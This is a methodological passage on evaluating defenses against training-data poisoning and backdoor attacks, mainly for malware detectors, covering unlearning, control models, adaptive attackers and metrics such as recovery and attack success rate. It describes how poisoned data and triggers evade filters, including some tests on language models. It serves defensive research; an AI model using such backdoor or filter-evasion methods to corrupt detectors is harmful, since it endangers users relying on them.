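Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of chosen training files from a finished model. The simplest way is to delete those files and retrain from scratch. If the deleted files are exactly the poisoned ones, this is oracle retraining, which only the experimenter can do because nobody else has the full list of poisoned files. Approximate unlearning is meant to get the same result in less time by adjusting the existing model, for example by updating its weights to increase the loss on the unwanted files.

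Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, gave eight approximate unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned samples. They tested image classifiers and language models against availability, targeted and backdoor attacks, and a fourth attack that hides detectable noise in the training data. No method undid all of the attacks, even with a fairly large computing budget, and each method's success depended on the task. *MUBox* (2025) also reports that results differed widely between attacks on image classifiers when the poisoned data was already identified. One method maintained accuracy on ordinary images when unlearning 2,500 flipped labels, but not 5,000.

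In practice, defenders rarely have a complete list of the poisoned samples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining fails if unidentified poison stays in the data, because the new model learns the trigger again. Their method starts with a known subset of the poison and tries to remove the whole trigger from the model's weights. It lowered accuracy by 1.41 points on average, compared with 5.68 for the method it builds on. Adjusting weights could therefore work better than retraining when the list is incomplete, though retraining is still the standard to match when the list is complete.

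The value of such savings depends on the detector. Severi and colleagues note that security models are often small enough to retrain with little computation, so approximate unlearning with a full list has little advantage for them. It could be more useful for a large network, or for a model whose owner no longer has all the training data.

### What the defender must provide

The table lists what each defense requires in the form described above. The computing times are rough estimates, given as multiples of one ordinary training run.

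| Defense | Trusted data | Estimate of the poisoning rate | Access | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest or clustering | None | Share to delete, or limits on group size | Training data | Scoring or grouping, plus one training run |
| Spectral signatures | None | Upper bound on the number of poisoned files | Training data and the network's internal representations | Two training runs |
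| Nearest-neighbor relabeling | Validation set for choosing *k* | Not required, but the best *k* depends on it | Training data | Up to 5 billion comparisons for 100,000 files, plus one training run |
| Fine-tuning | Small clean set | None | Model weights | A fraction of one run |
| PBP | 1% to 10% of the training set in the tests | None | Weights of a network with batch normalization | Two short runs on the trusted set |
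| Grouping by loss (Severi and colleagues, 2024) | None | None, but the defender must choose a stopping point | Training data; any type of model | Grouping, plus about 17 runs, many on partial data |
| Deep Partition Aggregation | None | None, but the number of models limits the guarantee | Training data | Many small runs, and a vote from every model on each scanned file |
| Approximate unlearning | A list of poisoned files, complete or partial | Follows from a complete list | Model weights and the listed files, often other training data too | Usually less than one run |

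Comparing plain fine-tuning with PBP is fair if both use the same network and the same trusted files. Isolation forest and the 2024 grouping defense are also comparable, since neither needs trusted data, but the experimenter should give isolation forest a realistic guess of the poisoning rate instead of the true one. Comparing approximate unlearning with a filter is unfair if only the unlearning method gets the list of poisoned files. The better comparison for approximate unlearning is oracle retraining, which uses the same list.

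PBP and a filter are not directly comparable either, because PBP has trusted files that the filter lacks. The experimenter can add those files to the filtered training data, and should also train a new detector on the trusted files alone. In the main Windows test of PBP, the trusted set contained 60,000 files, as many as the whole training set in the 2024 grouping experiments. The tree-based detectors in those experiments had F1 scores of about 98% on ordinary files, while PBP's accuracy was about 96.5%. Because the models differ, we can't tell from these figures which approach is better. A detector trained only on trusted files might still miss triggered malware that evades even a clean model, but it would contain no backdoor, and a repair method that needs 60,000 trusted files should have to outperform it.

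## Control models, equal tuning and attackers who know the defense

A defended model may do better than the poisoned model for reasons other than the defense. The trusted files alone might explain the improvement, or the attack might have been so weak that any change in training would have stopped it. To rule out such explanations, the experimenter has to train several more detectors, treat all defenses equally and include an attacker who knows which defense to expect.

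### The models to train

A fair comparison needs seven models. Each of them, apart from the defended model itself, can rule out a different explanation of the results.

| Model | Training data | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Data without the poison | The detector would have misjudged these files anyway |
| Poisoned model | Poisoned data | The attack never worked |
| Defended model | Poisoned data, with the defense | None, since this is the result to explain |
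| Defense applied to clean data | Data without the poison, with the defense | Leftover poison caused all the new errors |
| Oracle retraining | Poisoned data minus exactly the poisoned samples | No filter could have done better |
| Trusted set alone | Only the trusted files | The trusted files did all the work |
| Random removal | Poisoned data minus as many random samples as the defense removed | Any deletion of that size would have helped |

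Oracle retraining, in which the experimenter deletes every poisoned file and trains again, is most informative when the attacker changed the labels of existing files. Deleting those files leaves less data than the clean model had, so even a perfect filter may not restore the clean model's performance, and a defense that corrects the labels can do better than the oracle. If the attacker only added files, deleting them restores the clean training set. The retrained model then differs from the clean model only by chance, and comparing the two is mainly a check on the experimenter's records.

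The experimenter should randomly delete as many files from each class as the defense did, because a change in the class ratio can itself shift the detection rate. For a relabeling defense, the control is to delete the files that the defense would relabel. If deletion works as well as relabeling, the new labels do not improve the defense.

Applying the defense to clean data matters because defenders seldom know whether their data is poisoned. A defense called ABL picks out a portion of the training images as probable poison and makes the model unlearn them. *Trap and Replace* (2022) explains that this can do harm when there is no poison, because the model then unlearns clean images. Any filter that always deletes a fixed share of the files has a similar problem.

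### When the trusted files do all the work

Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 files in a training set carry a clean-label backdoor. A defense uses 5,000 separate trusted files to choose 8,000 training files to delete. The table gives invented results, with every threshold set for a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Detection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 95% | 6% |
| Poisoned model | 95% | 90% |
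| Defended model | 91% | 10% |
| Defense applied to clean data | 91% | 9% |
| Oracle retraining | 95% | 6% |
| Random removal of 8,000 files | 95% | 89% |
| Trusted set alone | 91% | 9% |

In the first three rows, the defense cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 10% and lowers detection by only four percentage points. But a detector trained on just the 5,000 trusted files does as well, so the defender could have discarded the other 100,000. The defense also lowers detection to 91% when applied to clean data, so the loss can be explained without leftover poison.

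With 500 trusted files, the defense would be worth having if the trusted-only detector found 75% of the malware and the defended model still found 90%.

*Weaker Than You Think* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2023; a different team from the one that tracked antivirus labels) found this problem in experiments on methods for learning from cheap, error-prone labels. The methods, tested on eight English text datasets, used clean validation examples to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and two also used them to weight or correct the noisy labels. Training a language model directly on those clean examples beat all the specialized methods in almost all cases. For most of the classification tasks, 10 to 20 clean examples per class were enough to match the specialized methods. Without clean validation examples, the specialized methods did barely better than the noisy labels themselves.

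Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reply in *Stronger Than You Think* that the older datasets were too easy. They measure the crossover point, the number of trusted labels at which training on those labels alone overtakes methods that also use noisy ones. It was below 200 on four of six older datasets but above 1,000 on two harder ones. On a third harder dataset, where the task was to find unfair terms in contracts, there were too few trusted labels to reach the crossover point.

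The crossover point would be useful for poisoning defenses too. The experimenter can train the defended and the trusted-only detector with 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 trusted files and report where their curves cross. Reaching the crossover probably takes more trusted data for malware than for text, because both teams started from language models already trained on large amounts of text, while most malware detectors are trained from scratch.

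### What a review of 183 papers found

In a November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues examined how often researchers leave out such checks in backdoor-defense papers from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences). Only about 5% reported how long the defense takes to run, and most didn't discuss how it affects a clean model. The 58% figure contradicts the claim in the review's introduction that researchers almost never test adaptive attackers, but it doesn't measure how demanding those tests were.

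The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments on about 15 defenses, using five attacks, four types of neural network and three image datasets. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.5% to 20% of the training set, and some runs had no poison. The table gives average accuracy in the runs without poison for five of the defenses. CIFAR-100 has small images in 100 classes, and ImageNet-1K has over a million images in 1,000 classes.

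| Defense, with no attack | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.9% | 69.4% |
| ABL | 79.9% | 69.7% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 0.1% |
| Trap and Replace | 55.3% | 14.7% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 1.2% |
| Meta-Sift | 12.6% | 70.9% |

On CIFAR-100, four of the five defenses caused losses of 12 to 67 percentage points in unpoisoned networks. The averages leave out failed runs, so the rows may not cover exactly the same networks, but that can't explain losses this large.

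The results also conflict with those in *Trap and Replace*, which reports that its own method and I-BAU kept acceptable accuracy on clean data while ABL did not. That test used CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes. In the review, ABL's accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 data matched the undefended average, so ABL may have unlearned very little there. How much a defense lowers accuracy on clean data apparently depends on the dataset and settings, so an experimenter can't take the figure from another paper.

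All the review's experiments use images, although the 183 papers include PBP, the repair method for malware detectors. The review's percentages therefore don't apply to malware, where the features and triggers are different and many detectors are not neural networks. Malware defenses also need to be tested without an attack, and this may be more pressing than it is for images. If a detector scans a million benign files a day, a defense that raises its false positive rate by one percentage point causes 10,000 extra false alarms a day, even when nobody is attacking.

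### Giving every defense the same conditions

Experimenters should test all defenses on the same detector, with the same training files, poison and targets. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) does this for attacks by drawing the targets at random once and reusing them for every method. If one defense works only on neural networks, the experimenter can compare all of them on a neural network, but should also test a tree-based detector with no defense, since a defender could choose that instead.

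Defenses being compared also need the same trusted labels. *NT-ML* (2025) compares image defenses with trusted sets of 1%, 5% and 10% of the training set. At 1%, some attacks succeeded around 80% of the time or more against several defenses. NT-ML, the paper's own method, did best at 1%, but its lead narrowed with the larger sets. Giving one defense 10% and another 1% would therefore be a poor test of which is better. In their tests of PBP, Nguyen and colleagues gave all six methods the same trusted files.

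Equal tuning means that every method, including the control models, gets the same number of attempts at finding good settings, the same validation files and the same selection rule. A badly tuned trusted-only detector would make any defense look useful. The selection rule can't use the attack's success rate in the final test, because a real defender wouldn't know it. One solution is to tune all the defenses on one attack and test them on another.

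### Default or tuned settings

Abad and colleagues did no tuning and ran each defense with the settings in its published code. They consider this the only fair and realistic option, but admit that it probably understated how well several defenses can perform. There is a good case for default settings, because a defender who has never seen the attack has nothing to tune against, and an experimenter who leaves the settings alone can't favor one defense over another.

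A default is usually a setting that worked on the developer's own data. Without an attack, Meta-Sift's accuracy was 12.6% on one image dataset and 70.9% on another, while NAD did well on the first and very poorly on the second. Which defense came out best therefore depended on the dataset. Tuning might have narrowed these gaps, although we can't tell from the review whether it would. Malware features differ from images much more than the two image datasets differ from each other, so there is little reason to rely on defaults from image research when testing malware detectors.

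Malware studies should therefore present tuned results as the main ones, with default results beside them. A large gap between the two indicates that the defense needs careful tuning. Studies should not compare a new defense that its developers have tuned for weeks with older ones left at default settings. The review's guidelines rule this out by requiring that all defenses either use default settings or receive the same tuning effort.

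### Comparing running times

Running times are comparable only on the same hardware, and they should include every step: the first training run, the scoring of files, the retraining and any tuning. The review recommends reporting them next to the time for training without a defense. If ordinary training takes two hours, a total of three hours with a defense is 1.5 times as long, and a total of 30 hours is 15 times as long. A company that retrains once a month could use either defense, but one that retrains every day could use only the three-hour one. The time needed to scan a file also matters, especially for defenses that combine the votes of many models.

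The experimenter should also time each defense on clean data. In the review, some defenses ran faster when there was no backdoor and others ran slower.

The results table should list every timeout as a failure, because if an average covers only completed runs, a defense's score can improve when it fails on the hard cases. Three of the review's defenses failed to complete within 10 hours in some settings. One of them, PDB, produced no results on ImageNet-1K, yet it was among the three most consistent defenses on the review's measure of how much attack success varies between datasets. Abad and colleagues point out this problem themselves.

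### Why weak attacks flatter a defense

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested how much an attack's success depends on experimental details. They rebuilt four published attacks on image classifiers in settings close to the originals and ran each 100 times. Success rates ranged from 69% to 92%. Then the team changed one condition at a time.

Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, which is standard practice, cut the success of two targeted attacks from 92% to 51% and from 88% to 19%. Switching to a more common type of network cut the success of a backdoor attack from 69% to 18%. Even at a constant poisoning rate of 1%, success varied with the size of the training set, with no consistent trend. Some of the original papers had tested only one pair of classes, such as frogs and airplanes, and success changed dramatically when the team drew pairs at random. The equivalent in malware research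 is testing a single malware family or target program.

None of these changes was a defense, but a defense that happens to include one, for example by retraining with a different algorithm, gets the credit for stopping the attack. The experimenter should therefore train the poisoned model exactly like the defended one, leaving out only the step meant to deal with the poison.

In one of its standardized tests, the team trained networks from scratch with 500 poisoned images among 50,000. Five of six attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the sixth succeeded 26% of the time. A defense that did nothing would look almost perfect against those five. An experiment can't reveal much about a defense unless at least one attack seriously damages the poisoned model.

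An attack that does serious damage can still be a weak test of a defense if its designer didn't consider defenses. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that each deleted the most unusual 5% of training examples in each class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters. They then designed attacks to evade the filters, adding three poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. These attacks raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a movie-review classifier from 12% to 29%.

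One filter deletes the examples that a model fits worst. An older attack on this filter raised the spam error to only 10.0%, while an improved version that took the filter into account raised it to 23.7%. Testing only the older attack would have greatly overstated how well the filter works.

The classifiers were linear, and the attacker knew the training data, the test data and the training procedure, which is more than most real attackers know. When the defender used a different training algorithm or loss function than the attacker expected, the same filter prevented much of the damage. The results are therefore close to a worst case, but they show that success against older attacks did not predict success against informed ones.

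Similar evidence exists for other filters. Kozák and Jureček describe an earlier experiment in which a targeted attack designed to evade a distance-based filter succeeded 91% of the time, even though the filter removed 15% of the training data. The poison made up a large share of that data, also 15%.

Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to adapt to the defense. Yang and colleagues say six defenses did poorly against Bi-Iocane because all six assume that poisoned files look abnormal in some way. Bi-Iocane's files are valid Windows programs that look ordinary to the detector. It makes sense to run attacks like this first, because a defense that fails against them doesn't need an adaptive test.

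### What an adaptive test must show

A report of an adaptive test should state what the attacker knows and can do. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), which presents an image defense, assumes that the attacker has the clean dataset and knows the type of network, but cannot interfere with training once the poisoned data is released. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) assumes in its main experiments that the attacker is unaware of the defense, which is the easier case to defend against, and covers the informed attacker in an appendix.

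The attack also has to target whatever the defense relies on. The CLIP-guided defense uses two models to find suspicious images, and the paper's appendix describes a separate attempt to mislead each. An experimenter testing this kind of defense should also try to mislead both models at once.

The adapted poison must still work when there is no defense. Suppose an ordinary backdoor succeeds 90% of the time without the defense and 10% with it. If an adapted version succeeds 70% of the time without the defense and 65% with it, the defense has failed, even though the adaptation lowered the attack's success rate on the undefended model from 90% to 70%. If the figures are 70% and 12%, the defense has withstood this attack. If the adapted version succeeds only 12% of the time even without the defense, the adaptation has broken the attack, and the test doesn't show whether the defense can stop a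 working one.

The adapted attack should be allowed the same number of poisoned files as the ordinary one, and for malware it has to work with real files, not only with feature vectors.

The effort put into the attack matters as much as the tuning of the defense. Koh and colleagues needed 286 minutes to compute one attack that raised the spam classifier's error to 17%, and 27 seconds to compute another. An experimenter who tried only the slower attack and stopped after an hour would have wrongly concluded that the filters worked. Experimenters should therefore report how long they searched for an attack and how many variants they tried. Ideally, somebody other than the defense's developers should design the attack, because the developers have little to gain from breaking their own method.

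A defense that passes a test has withstood one attacker with one level of knowledge, and a better attack or a longer search might still succeed. Only a mathematical guarantee covers untried attacks, and it holds only under its assumptions. The attacks by Koh and colleagues hardly affected a classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. For that dataset, an earlier proof had shown that two of the filters together limit the harm any attack can do with so little poison. The spam classifier had no such proof, although its filters had stopped every earlier attack the team tried.

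## Measuring whether a defense restores performance

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 malicious and 9,000 benign files. The clean model detects 95% of the malware and the poisoned model 60%, and both have a false positive rate of 1%. The defended model detects 90% of the malware but has a false positive rate of 5%. The defense restores most of the lost detection rate, but the added false positives make the defended model less accurate than the poisoned one. Experimenters should therefore choose their metrics before they see any results, or they may be tempted to pick the metric that favors their defense.

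### Accuracy, precision and F1

The usual metrics for a single threshold all come from four counts: true positives (TP), false negatives (FN), false positives (FP) and true negatives (TN).

- Detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all files, the share of verdicts that are correct
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are correct
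- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate

| | Clean model | Poisoned model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware flagged (TP) | 950 | 600 | 900 |
| Malware missed (FN) | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| False alarms (FP) | 90 | 90 | 450 |
| Benign files passed (TN) | 8,910 | 8,910 | 8,550 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Precision | 91.3% | 87.0% | 66.7% |
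| F1 | 0.931 | 0.710 | 0.766 |

The poisoned model misses 350 more malicious files than the clean model, but accuracy falls by only 3.5 percentage points because nine-tenths of the test files are benign. A program that flagged nothing would be 90% accurate. F1 drops much further because it leaves out true negatives, but it combines missed malware with false alarms, so a reader can't tell which of the two changed.

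*On the impact of dataset size and class imbalance* (2022) uses neither metric for its realistic tests of Windows detectors. It reports the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, arguing that F1 is needlessly complicated once the false positive rate is fixed. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp and colleagues found that more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed used metrics that were at least partly unsuitable.

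### How much of the damage the defense undoes

Recovery is the share of the damage that a defense undoes:

recovery = (defended − poisoned) / (clean − poisoned).

It is 0% if the defended model is no better than the poisoned one and 100% if it matches the clean model. In the example, the answer depends heavily on the metric:

| Metric | Calculation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | (90 − 60) / (95 − 60) | 86% |
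| F1 | (0.766 − 0.710) / (0.931 − 0.710) | 25% |
| Accuracy | (94.5 − 95.1) / (98.6 − 95.1) | −17% |
| Precision | (66.7 − 87.0) / (91.3 − 87.0) | about −460% |
| False positive rate | (5 − 1) / (1 − 1) | Undefined |

Compared with the poisoned model, the defended model catches 300 more malicious files and raises 360 more false alarms. The detection rate does not include false alarms. Accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so it falls by 0.6 points, a net loss of 60 correct verdicts. F1 improves slightly because the gain in detection outweighs the loss of precision. The attack never changed the false positive rate, so there was nothing to recover on that measure, and all the extra false alarms come from the defense.

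A defender may consider a missed malicious file worse than a false alarm. If it is *w* times as bad, the defense is worthwhile on this test set when 300*w* is greater than 360, or *w* is above 1.2. Most defenders would probably accept that trade-off, but malware makes up a much smaller share of the files on an ordinary computer than in this test set, so *w* would have to be higher there.

The ratio of malicious to benign files also affects the recovery figures. With 1,000 malicious and 1,000 benign files and the same detection and false positive rates, recovery would be 74% by accuracy and 79% by F1. It would still be 86% by detection rate, which doesn't depend on this ratio. Experimenters comparing recovery across datasets should therefore calculate it from the detection rate, with the false positive rate held fixed.

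Recovery is unstable when the attack did little damage, because the denominator is then close to zero. Suppose that out of 1,000 malicious files, the clean model flags 950 and the poisoned model flags 945. Recovery is 200% if the defended model flags 955 and −200% if it flags 935. These outcomes differ by only 20 files, and retraining the same detector with a different random seed might cause much of that difference. In such cases the experimenter should report the three detection rates and leave out the ratio.

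### Comparing models at the same false positive rate

The defended model might detect more malware and raise more false alarms simply because its threshold is lower, not because the defense repaired it. We can't tell from the figures so far, because they compare the poisoned model at a 1% false positive rate with the defended model at 5%. We also need the poisoned model's detection rate at 5% and the defended model's at 1%. The two sets of invented results below both fit the original example.

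| | False positive rate | Clean | Poisoned | Defended | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1% | 95% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| First case | 5% | 98% | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Second case | 1% | 95% | 60% | 82% | 63% |
| Second case | 5% | 98% | 68% | 90% | 73% |

In the first case, the defender could have got the same result by lowering the poisoned model's threshold. In the second, the defense repaired much of the damage, though less than the original 86% suggested.

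The ROC curve shows the detection rate at every possible false positive rate. The area under it, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious file gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The four counts at one threshold are not enough to calculate it. The AUC suits a detector that ranks a backlog of files so analysts can check the likeliest malware first. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* distinguishes this use from replacing an antivirus product. For a detector that blocks files automatically, most of the curve is irrelevant, because nobody would run it at a false positive rate of 20%.

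A detector can have a high AUC and still be useless. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, on benign programs built with a set of development tools absent from its training data. The AUC was 0.958, but the network detected no malware at a false positive rate of 1% or lower. It scored 18% of these benign programs above 0.999, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also missed the malware.

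Ranking detectors by AUC can also favor one that performs worse at low false positive rates. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), a different team from the one behind the repair method PBP, compared several models on EMBER 2018 in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*. Logistic regression had a slightly higher AUC than MalConv, 0.973 against 0.971. But the area under the curve up to a 0.1% false positive rate was zero for logistic regression and 0.033 for MalConv, out of a possible 0.1.

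The precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate, exposes some of these problems. Joyce and colleagues tested their detector on the malware in EMBER2024 that antivirus engines initially missed, together with about 303,000 benign files. The area under the ROC curve was 0.954, but the area under the precision-recall curve was only 0.572. The area under the precision-recall curve depends on the class ratio, here about 48 benign files per malicious one, so it should be compared only between models tested at the same ratio.

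### Who sets the threshold, and on which files

The threshold has to come from validation files, because a defender must set it before the test files exist. According to Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, researchers in every earlier malware study they knew of either picked the threshold on the test set or didn't explain how they chose it. In their own experiments, picking it on the test set changed the detection rate at a given false positive rate by more than 30% in some cases. The error generally grew as the permitted false positive rate fell.

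A threshold chosen on validation files may miss its target. With one tree-based detector, a threshold meant to give 0.1% false positives gave 0.149% on the test set. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues propose a score that penalizes such overshooting:

*C* = detection rate − max(actual − target, 0) / target,

where "actual" and "target" are false positive rates. With a target of 1%, the clean model in the example scores 0.95 and the poisoned model 0.60. The defended model scores 0.90 − 4 = −3.1. This penalty is harsh, and it may be too harsh where missed malware is very costly. It does make it impossible to win a comparison simply by exceeding the permitted rate.

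Each model needs its own threshold. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, notes that retraining tends to change a model's scores, so an old threshold can produce a different false positive rate afterwards. This could explain the defended model's 5% false positive rate if the experimenter reused the clean model's threshold. A fair comparison sets each of the three models' thresholds so that 1% of the benign validation files score above it.

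This rule requires only benign files, which are easier to collect than representative malware. Berlin tested a version of it on credit card transactions, setting thresholds on 59,706 legitimate ones and checking them on 139,315 others. A target false positive rate of 1% gave 1.023%, and a target of 0.1% gave 0.1005%. But the transactions were split at random, so there was no change in the data between the two groups. Canale applied a threshold set for 0.1% false positives to later files from BODMAS and got 0.35% and 0.62% in two of the months, although the AUC never fell below 0.9986. Experimenters should therefore report both the target and the measured false positive rate.

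If the threat model lets the attacker poison the validation files, the experimenter has to set the threshold using the poisoned files. When an attack is designed to cause false alarms, the defender can reset the threshold to bring false positives back to 1%, but the detector then misses more malware. The experimenter therefore needs to report the rates of false positives and missed malware at both the old and new thresholds, to show what users would experience before and after the reset.

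Measuring a very low false positive rate requires a very large test set. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues consider an estimate unreliable if the test set would produce fewer than 100 false alarms at the chosen rate. The 9,000 benign files in the example would produce 90 at a rate of 1%, slightly too few, and a rate of 0.1% would require 100,000 benign files. *SEED* (2026), a study of malware detection under concept drift, compares detectors at rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. One of its datasets, BODMAS, has 77,142 benign files. Even if all of them were in the test set, they would produce about eight false alarms at 0.01%, so small differences between detectors at that rate mean little.

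### A 5% false positive rate on one computer

Suppose a computer holds 100,000 benign files and 10 malicious ones, and the three models scan all of them.

| | Malware found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 9.5 on average | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Poisoned model | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Defended model | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

With the defense, the detector catches three more malicious files but raises 4,000 more false alarms. The defense is worth using only if missing a malicious file is more than 1,333 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas on the test set that threshold is 1.2 times.

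Even the clean model would raise too many false alarms here. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues write that companies want a false positive rate of at most 0.1% in practice, and preferably no more than 0.001%. On this computer, those rates would mean 100 false alarms and one false alarm, respectively.

The limit can also be a number of false alarms instead of a rate. Canale measures how many attacks a system finds within a fixed number of false alarms per day. In a simulated company network, simple rules that match known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks with 4,640 false alarms a day, but only 1% when the limit was 100 a day. This kind of limit would suit comparing poisoning defenses if the experimenter knows how many files the detector scans and how many alarms its operators can check.

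### Attack success and its baseline

A backdoor could leave the example detector's accuracy at 98.6% and its F1 at 0.931, the same as the clean model's, because ordinary test files don't contain the trigger. To measure the attack, the experimenter adds the trigger to the 950 malicious files that the clean model detects. If the poisoned model classifies 855 of them as benign, the attack success rate is 90%.

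*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) compares a backdoor attack with random label flips on small images of digits and clothes. The backdoor attack added a white square to between 5% and 20% of the training images and gave these images a false label. Depending on the dataset, model and poisoning rate, the trained models then gave the attacker's label to 96.7% to 100% of test images with the square, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Random label flips lowered the accuracy of one linear model by up to 7 points. A random forest lost less than 1 point from the flips, but the backdoor worked on it almost perfectly.

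An attack success rate also needs a clean-model baseline, because the trigger may fool a detector trained without poison. If the clean model also labels 570 of the 950 triggered files benign, the backdoor accounts for only 30 of the 90 percentage points in the attack success rate. *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) reports clean-model baselines for image classifiers. One kind of trigger succeeded 96.5% of the time on the poisoned classifier and 75.5% on the clean one, a gain of 21 points. Another succeeded 81.6% of the time on the poisoned classifier but only 40.9% on the clean one, a gain of 40.7 points, almost twice as large.

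The recovery formula also works for attack success rate, where the baseline matters even more. In the PBP tests by Nguyen and colleagues with 0.5% poison, recovery was 95% on Android malware, where the clean model's attack success rate was 0.01%. On Windows malware, where the clean model's rate was 70.2%, recovery was 281%. The paper also describes the clean model as missing almost 90% of the triggered Windows malware, and with that baseline recovery would be nearly 900%. A figure far above 100% usually means that the detector now flags more files as malware overall, so the false positive rate is the next thing to check.

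In their 2021 backdoor study, Severi and colleagues count only malware that the detector recognized before the attack, which excludes files it would have missed anyway. But if the experimenter runs this check on files without the trigger, it doesn't exclude malware that the trigger can hide even from an unpoisoned model. To exclude that malware too, the experimenter has to run the clean model on the files with the trigger in place.

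For targeted attacks, the success rate is the share of chosen files that the detector misjudges. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that averaging this rate over random targets can mislead, because it mixes targets that are easy to attack with hard ones. If an attack succeeds on all five easy targets and one of five hard ones, the average is 60%, but the rates for the two groups are 100% and 20%. The paper sorts targets by how consistently a model classifies them correctly during training on clean data. An experimenter could report a defense's results separately for each group, since a defense that protects only the hard targets adds little protection.

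Some studies merge attack success and accuracy into one number. *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025) and the PBP paper both use the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which is usually

(reduction in attack success − reduction in accuracy + 1) / 2,

with negative reductions counted as zero. Suppose a defense cuts attack success from 90% to 10% and accuracy from 98.6% to 94.5%, as in the example. The rating is 0.88. With no loss of accuracy it would be 0.90, so five times as many false alarms and twice as much missed malware cost only 0.02.

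It is better to set a limit on side effects first and then compare attack success. *Pick your Poison* (2023) does this for image classifiers by stopping a defense once accuracy has dropped by two percentage points. For malware detectors, the limit should apply to the false positive rate. In the example test set, a two-point drop in accuracy means 200 more misclassified files. If all of them were false alarms, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to 3.2%.

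### Finding the poison and repairing the detector

Defenses that search the training data for poison need separate metrics for that search. Poison recall is the share of poisoned samples that the defense flags, and poison precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned. Suppose a defense flags 3,000 of 100,000 training files, including 900 of the 1,000 poisoned ones. Its poison recall is 90% and its poison precision is 30%, so removing the flagged files would also discard 2,100 clean ones. Accuracy is misleading here because the defense classifies 97.8% of the files correctly, while a filter that flagged nothing would classify 99% correctly.

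In *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023), the true positive rate is the share of poisoned inputs that the defense isolates, and the false positive rate is the share of "benign" inputs that it isolates by mistake. These names can confuse readers of a malware study, who would take both rates to describe the detector. "Benign," which here means unpoisoned, is also ambiguous because a poisoned file in a clean-label attack is harmless software.

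A defense that finds more poison doesn't always produce a better detector. Severi and colleagues tried three filters on training data with 6,000 poisoned files and measured how much triggered malware the retrained detector caught. The table shows results for a neural network.

| Attack and filter | Poisoned files removed | Triggered malware caught before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous trigger, clustering | 3,075 | 41.0% | 35.1% |
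| Conspicuous trigger, spectral signatures | 906 | 41.0% | 64.1% |
| Conspicuous trigger, isolation forest | 6,000 | 41.0% | 99.99% |
| Stealthy trigger, spectral signatures | 904 | 84.6% | 96.9% |

With the conspicuous trigger, clustering removed more than three times as much poison as spectral signatures, but the detector did worse than with no defense. Clustering also removed about 138,000 files labeled benign, nearly half of the benign training data, compared with 45,000 for spectral signatures. Losing that much data may have changed what the network learned, and chance could account for part of the difference. With the stealthy trigger, spectral signatures found only 15% of the poison, but the attack almost disappeared. Poison recall alone would have made clustering look better than spectral signatures on the first attack and made spectral signatures look like a failure on the second.

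The search metrics still help explain a result. If a filter finds all the poison but the detector remains weak, the cause is probably the good files it removed. If the filter finds little poison but the detector recovers, the retraining itself may have weakened the attack. A control that removes files at random can test this.

### The minimum to report

Many backdoor papers leave out figures that a reader needs to calculate recovery. Abad and colleagues found that only about 48% of defenses at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences came with accuracy on clean data. Many papers also omitted the attack success rate without a defense. The main metric for a malware experiment depends on the attack:

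| Attack | Main metric |
|---|---|
| Availability, to hide malware | Detection rate at a fixed false positive rate |
| Availability, to cause false alarms | False positive rate at the old threshold, then detection rate after resetting it |
| Targeted | Number of chosen files misjudged, out of how many, with easy and hard targets separate |
| Backdoor | Attack success rate on triggered files, at a fixed false positive rate |

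Whatever the attack, a report should include at least the following for the clean, poisoned and defended models:

1. The four counts on the same ordinary test files, from which readers can calculate accuracy, precision and F1 themselves.
2. The detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and at 0.1% if there are enough benign files, with thresholds set on validation data and the actual false positive rates beside them.
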